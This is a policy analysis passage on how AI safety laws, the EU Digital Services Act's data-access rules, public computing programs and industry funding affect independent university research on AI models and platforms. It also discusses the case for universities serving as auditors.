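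New York exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York State," but only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Columbia could rely on this exemption but the Ohio team couldn't, even if people in New York used both universities' models. California's SB 53 has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final New York law also removed a different problem for academics. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original version covered "distilled" models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, and that the final version doesn't.

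Both the New York law and the federal bill also state that sharing a model mainly for evaluation is not deployment. A developer could therefore give a university an unreleased model without first publishing the transparency report that a release requires. The Ohio team could send its weights to a second laboratory for checking. The exemption wouldn't cover posting them for anyone to use, because most downloaders wouldn't be evaluating the model. The rule removes an excuse for refusing access, but it doesn't require any company to grant it.

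### What academics feared from SB 1047

In 2024, prominent academics disagreed publicly about whether California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would damage university research. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

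The final version treated people who fine-tuned such a model as its developers only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The Ohio team would have needed 12,500 times as much computing power to reach the computing threshold. Even so, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in *Fortune* that the bill would harm academic AI. She expected companies to stop releasing model weights, which universities depend on, if the law held them responsible for what strangers did with modified versions. She also thought the shutdown requirement would discourage open development.

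Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill. They feared that the next generation of models could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and thought that companies shouldn't decide for themselves how careful to be. Bengio replied to Li in the same magazine that the cost thresholds would keep the duties from applying to academics. Amendments had also limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled.

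Bengio was right about the direct burden, but that doesn't answer Li's main point, which was about how companies would react. The company that trained the Ohio team's model would still have had to take reasonable care over lightly modified copies. Nobody has tested her prediction, because the California and New York laws that followed contain no such duty. Lawmakers who want such a duty could limit it, for open weights, to misuse the company should have foreseen and could have made harder before release.

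Li was also building a start-up whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Readers needed to know this, although it doesn't make her argument wrong.

### How Europe makes platforms share data

Exemptions leave researchers dependent on companies' goodwill, which can disappear quickly. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew its free research API in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. AI developers could end their research programs in the same way.

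Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes access a legal duty for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers ask the company itself for public data, such as posts and likes. For internal data, such as which posts a platform showed to which users, they go through a regulator:

1. The researcher chooses the data. Platforms have to publish catalogs of their internal data, since nobody can ask for data they don't know exists.
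2. She applies through an EU portal to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator, in the platform's home country or her own. Her own coordinator would forward the application, often to Ireland, where most of the largest platforms have their EU base.
3. The coordinator in the platform's home country vets her. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* lists the conditions: she must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, protect the data, show that she needs it, study a systemic risk or the measures against it, and publish the results free of charge.
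4. If she passes, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on two grounds: it doesn't have the data, or sharing it would significantly endanger the service's security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative.
6. The coordinator decides on the changes within another 15 days. It can end her access later if she no longer meets the conditions.

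The great advantage over developers' own programs is that the company doesn't choose the researchers and can't simply say no.

The procedure for internal data has produced few results so far. Researchers who applied for TikTok data on the portal's first day, October 28, 2025, waited until February 19 to hear that they had failed five of the seven conditions. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the Irish regulator found, among other things, that they had not explained their independence from commercial interests fully enough or justified the amount of data they requested. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and nobody had received any data. A Commission official told Brandstätter that the process was improving.

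Most of the reasons given to the TikTok applicants were about missing explanations, which suggests clearer forms would help. Regulators could also vet a university's data security once and reuse the result for each application. A French committee that controls access to government data shows that the workload is manageable. It handles nearly 750 requests a year covering 579 sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, and is considering broader authorizations to speed up the work.

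### What the fine against X established

The duty to share public data has applied since 2023. The Commission first enforced it in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), which analyses the leaked decision, X had no defined process for applications in the first five months and approved none. In May 2024, it was accepting 4.7% of applications. Three part-time employees assessed them. X sometimes asked an applicant for more information about one point, then rejected the application over another.

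Under the decision, platforms also can't charge eligible researchers for public data, which X had been selling for $5,000 a month or more. They can't reject people for lacking a university affiliation or living outside the EU, as long as they study risks within the EU. Their terms can't forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. These protections go further than any that AI testers have in the United States, where they can still lose their accounts for breaking a chatbot's terms.

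In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to give researchers free access, process their applications faster and drop the contractual ban on scraping. According to its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), a board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, and the Commission added clarifications before approving it. X has six months to carry out the plan, followed by an outside audit. By the end of those six months, researchers will have waited more than three years for a right the law gave them in 2023.

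Access can also be incomplete. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users during two election campaigns, then looked for the same posts through the platforms' research tools. Instagram's tool excludes accounts with few followers, and this rule alone hid 49% of the posts. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible, and the rate was about twice as high for political content. TikTok's tool also provided only 32 of the 186 pieces of information its website sends to a user's browser. A study that relied on these tools would miss many posts that platforms had removed or shown less often. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gaps only because they had collected the posts independently.

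### Would the same duty work for AI models?

Europe will soon have a partial answer. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and the extra duties apply from January 2027. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026) reports the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it can search the web as well as answer prompts. OpenAI must assess risks that include harm to users' mental well-being, so a psychologist studying delusions could apply for data on long conversations. If she applied on February 1, 2027, and the Irish regulator took the full 80 working days, it would decide in late May. A dispute over trade secrets could last until late June.

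OpenAI might object that most of those conversations had nothing to do with web search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe the new duties as covering ChatGPT's search function. They expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising it. Claude and Gemini users would benefit only if the law also covered those products.

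Several parts of Article 40 would suit AI models. A public body could vet researchers, and developers could publish catalogs of their model versions, safety tests and usage records. Limiting developers to a short list of grounds for refusal, and requiring them to offer an alternative when they refuse, would be a big improvement on Anthropic's freedom to reject an application without explanation. The ruling on scraping also suggests that a developer's terms shouldn't be able to forbid eligible researchers from sending automated prompts to chatbots.

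A chatbot's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and every answer costs money to produce. A right to free public data would therefore have to become a right to a certain number of queries. X promised researchers "appropriate volumes of data," but nobody has defined that phrase, so an AI law should give a figure or a formula.

Confidentiality is a harder problem for AI developers than for social networks, because sharing a model's weights gives away the product, while sharing moderation records does not. An AI law should therefore give researchers a right to run experiments on the developer's servers, not to copy the weights. If the law let developers invoke trade secrets as broadly as the DSA lets platforms, they could challenge almost every request for internal information. The regulator would need technical staff who could judge whether a developer's proposed alternative would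 still let the researcher answer the question.

A threshold based on users would also miss some of the most dangerous models. A company might use a model only internally or sell it to 200 security firms and never approach 45 million users. For those models, capability or training compute is a better trigger.

Researchers would need ordinary accounts as well as official access, because a developer could, by accident or on purpose, give them a version of the model with different filters from the one customers use. The research tools on Instagram and TikTok similarly omitted posts that users saw. Sending the same prompts through both routes would reveal large differences.

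The Commission could address some of this in its review of the DSA. It is taking comments until January 22, 2027, and aims to finish by November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The DSA has no category for very large AI services, which is why ChatGPT was classified as a search engine.

### Who pays for the computing power?

Governments have started to build computing resources for researchers, but at very different scales. The figures below were announced at launch or by the end of 2025.

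| Program | Money | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, United States | Up to $35 million over five years for a center to run a permanent version; agencies and companies donate the pilot's computing | More than 400 research teams by mid-2025 |
| CalCompute, California | None in the law that established it | A plan for a public cloud, due by January 1, 2027 |
| Empire AI, New York | More than $400 million, including $275 million from the state | A shared computing center in Buffalo for member institutions |
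| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | £225 million | 5,448 Nvidia chips |
| JUPITER, Germany | About €500 million, half from the EU | About 24,000 Nvidia chips |

The NAIRR pilot is far smaller than the program a federal task force proposed in 2023, which would have cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. California's promise is even weaker. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists CalCompute as a public cloud that SB 53 creates, but the law only sets up a group to plan one, and only if the legislature funds it.

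If they ran nothing else and their chips matched the speed in the earlier H100 estimate, Isambard-AI would need about 530 days to train a model at the American threshold, and JUPITER about 120. No university is likely to get a national supercomputer to itself for that long. The Ohio team's fine-tuning would take 64 of those chips about 26 hours. Public machines of this size are therefore well suited to studying open-weight models, even if they can't be used to train rivals to the best commercial ones.

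They can't run closed models. When the NAIRR pilot began, OpenAI offered it up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society. The offer was generous, but it makes a public program depend on a gift from a company its users may want to criticize. A public fund could buy queries at normal prices and let independent reviewers choose the studies. The psychologist's comparison of three chatbots would cost about $7,400, so $10 million would pay for roughly 1,350 studies of that size. This would be the best use of a small budget, since the equipment already exists and the main obstacle is the cost of queries.

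### Can universities take the industry's money?

Medical research gives good reason to worry about industry funding. A 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, found that studies sponsored by drug and device manufacturers were 27% more likely than other studies to report favorable results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. The difference could come from which questions sponsors fund and how researchers interpret their data. Comparable evidence about AI research is scarce.

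Refusing money doesn't guarantee independence, either. In 2020, Meta worked with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US election. The academics took no payment from Meta, registered their plans in advance and didn't need its approval to publish. But Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics could ask only for data they knew about. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as an independent monitor, considered the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't recommend it as a model.

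Universities can reasonably accept industry support on conditions that deal with both problems. The researchers should choose the question and own the data, and the company should pay in advance so that it can't stop a study when early results look bad. The company could have 30 days to identify its confidential information in a draft, but no veto. The university should publish the contract and the amount. For studies that compare companies, it would be better for the companies to pay into a common fund and let a research council choose the projects.

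Rules about individual researchers aren't enough, because the university itself may have a financial interest in the developer. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Taken literally, this would prevent a university whose endowment owns shares in Alphabet from auditing Google. Regulators could sensibly ignore a small holding in an index fund, but not a large gift for a new computer science building or shares in a start-up that the developer might buy.

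### When the university becomes an auditor

California's SB 813 includes academic institutions in its definition of an AI auditor, so a university could apply to become a state-designated IVO. According to GovBuddy's copy of the law, an IVO may charge the companies it assesses reasonable market rates, but its pay can't depend on the result.

There is a good case for letting universities conduct audits. Qualified auditors are too few, and universities employ experts in biology, security and psychology whom most auditing firms lack. A university might also care more about its scientific reputation than a consultancy does when it sells other services to the company it audits.

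But even if paying for results is banned, an auditor will still want another contract. Suppose a university's safety laboratory receives $4 million a year in research grants and earns another $3 million from auditing one developer. If the developer leaves, the laboratory loses 43% of its income and may have to dismiss staff. A client might well leave after a bad report. Under the DSA, large platforms hire outside auditors to check how they handle systemic risks, and Bekavac and Palmieri report that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round.

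The money could also affect colleagues not involved in the audit. If a psychologist at the same university finds that the developer's chatbot worsens delusions, her dean may think about the $3 million before announcing her paper. She could also lose access elsewhere if a European regulator doubts that her department is independent of commercial interests. New York's exemption wouldn't cover the audit work, because it protects only academic research.

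The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require auditors to review documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. A doctoral student could spend a year on such an audit and be unable to use any of it in her thesis.

A university that wants to audit should do it through a separate unit with its own professional staff and budget. It should publish what each client pays and cap the share of the unit's income that comes from any one client. Its contracts should leave every other researcher at the university free to test the client's products and publish the results.

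States could also use universities' expertise without making developers their clients. New York's law already charges large developers for the cost of administering it. Legislators could raise that charge to pay universities to repeat a random sample of commercial audits selected by the state. The university would be paid whether it confirmed or overturned the first auditor's verdict, and the developer couldn't replace it with another auditor.
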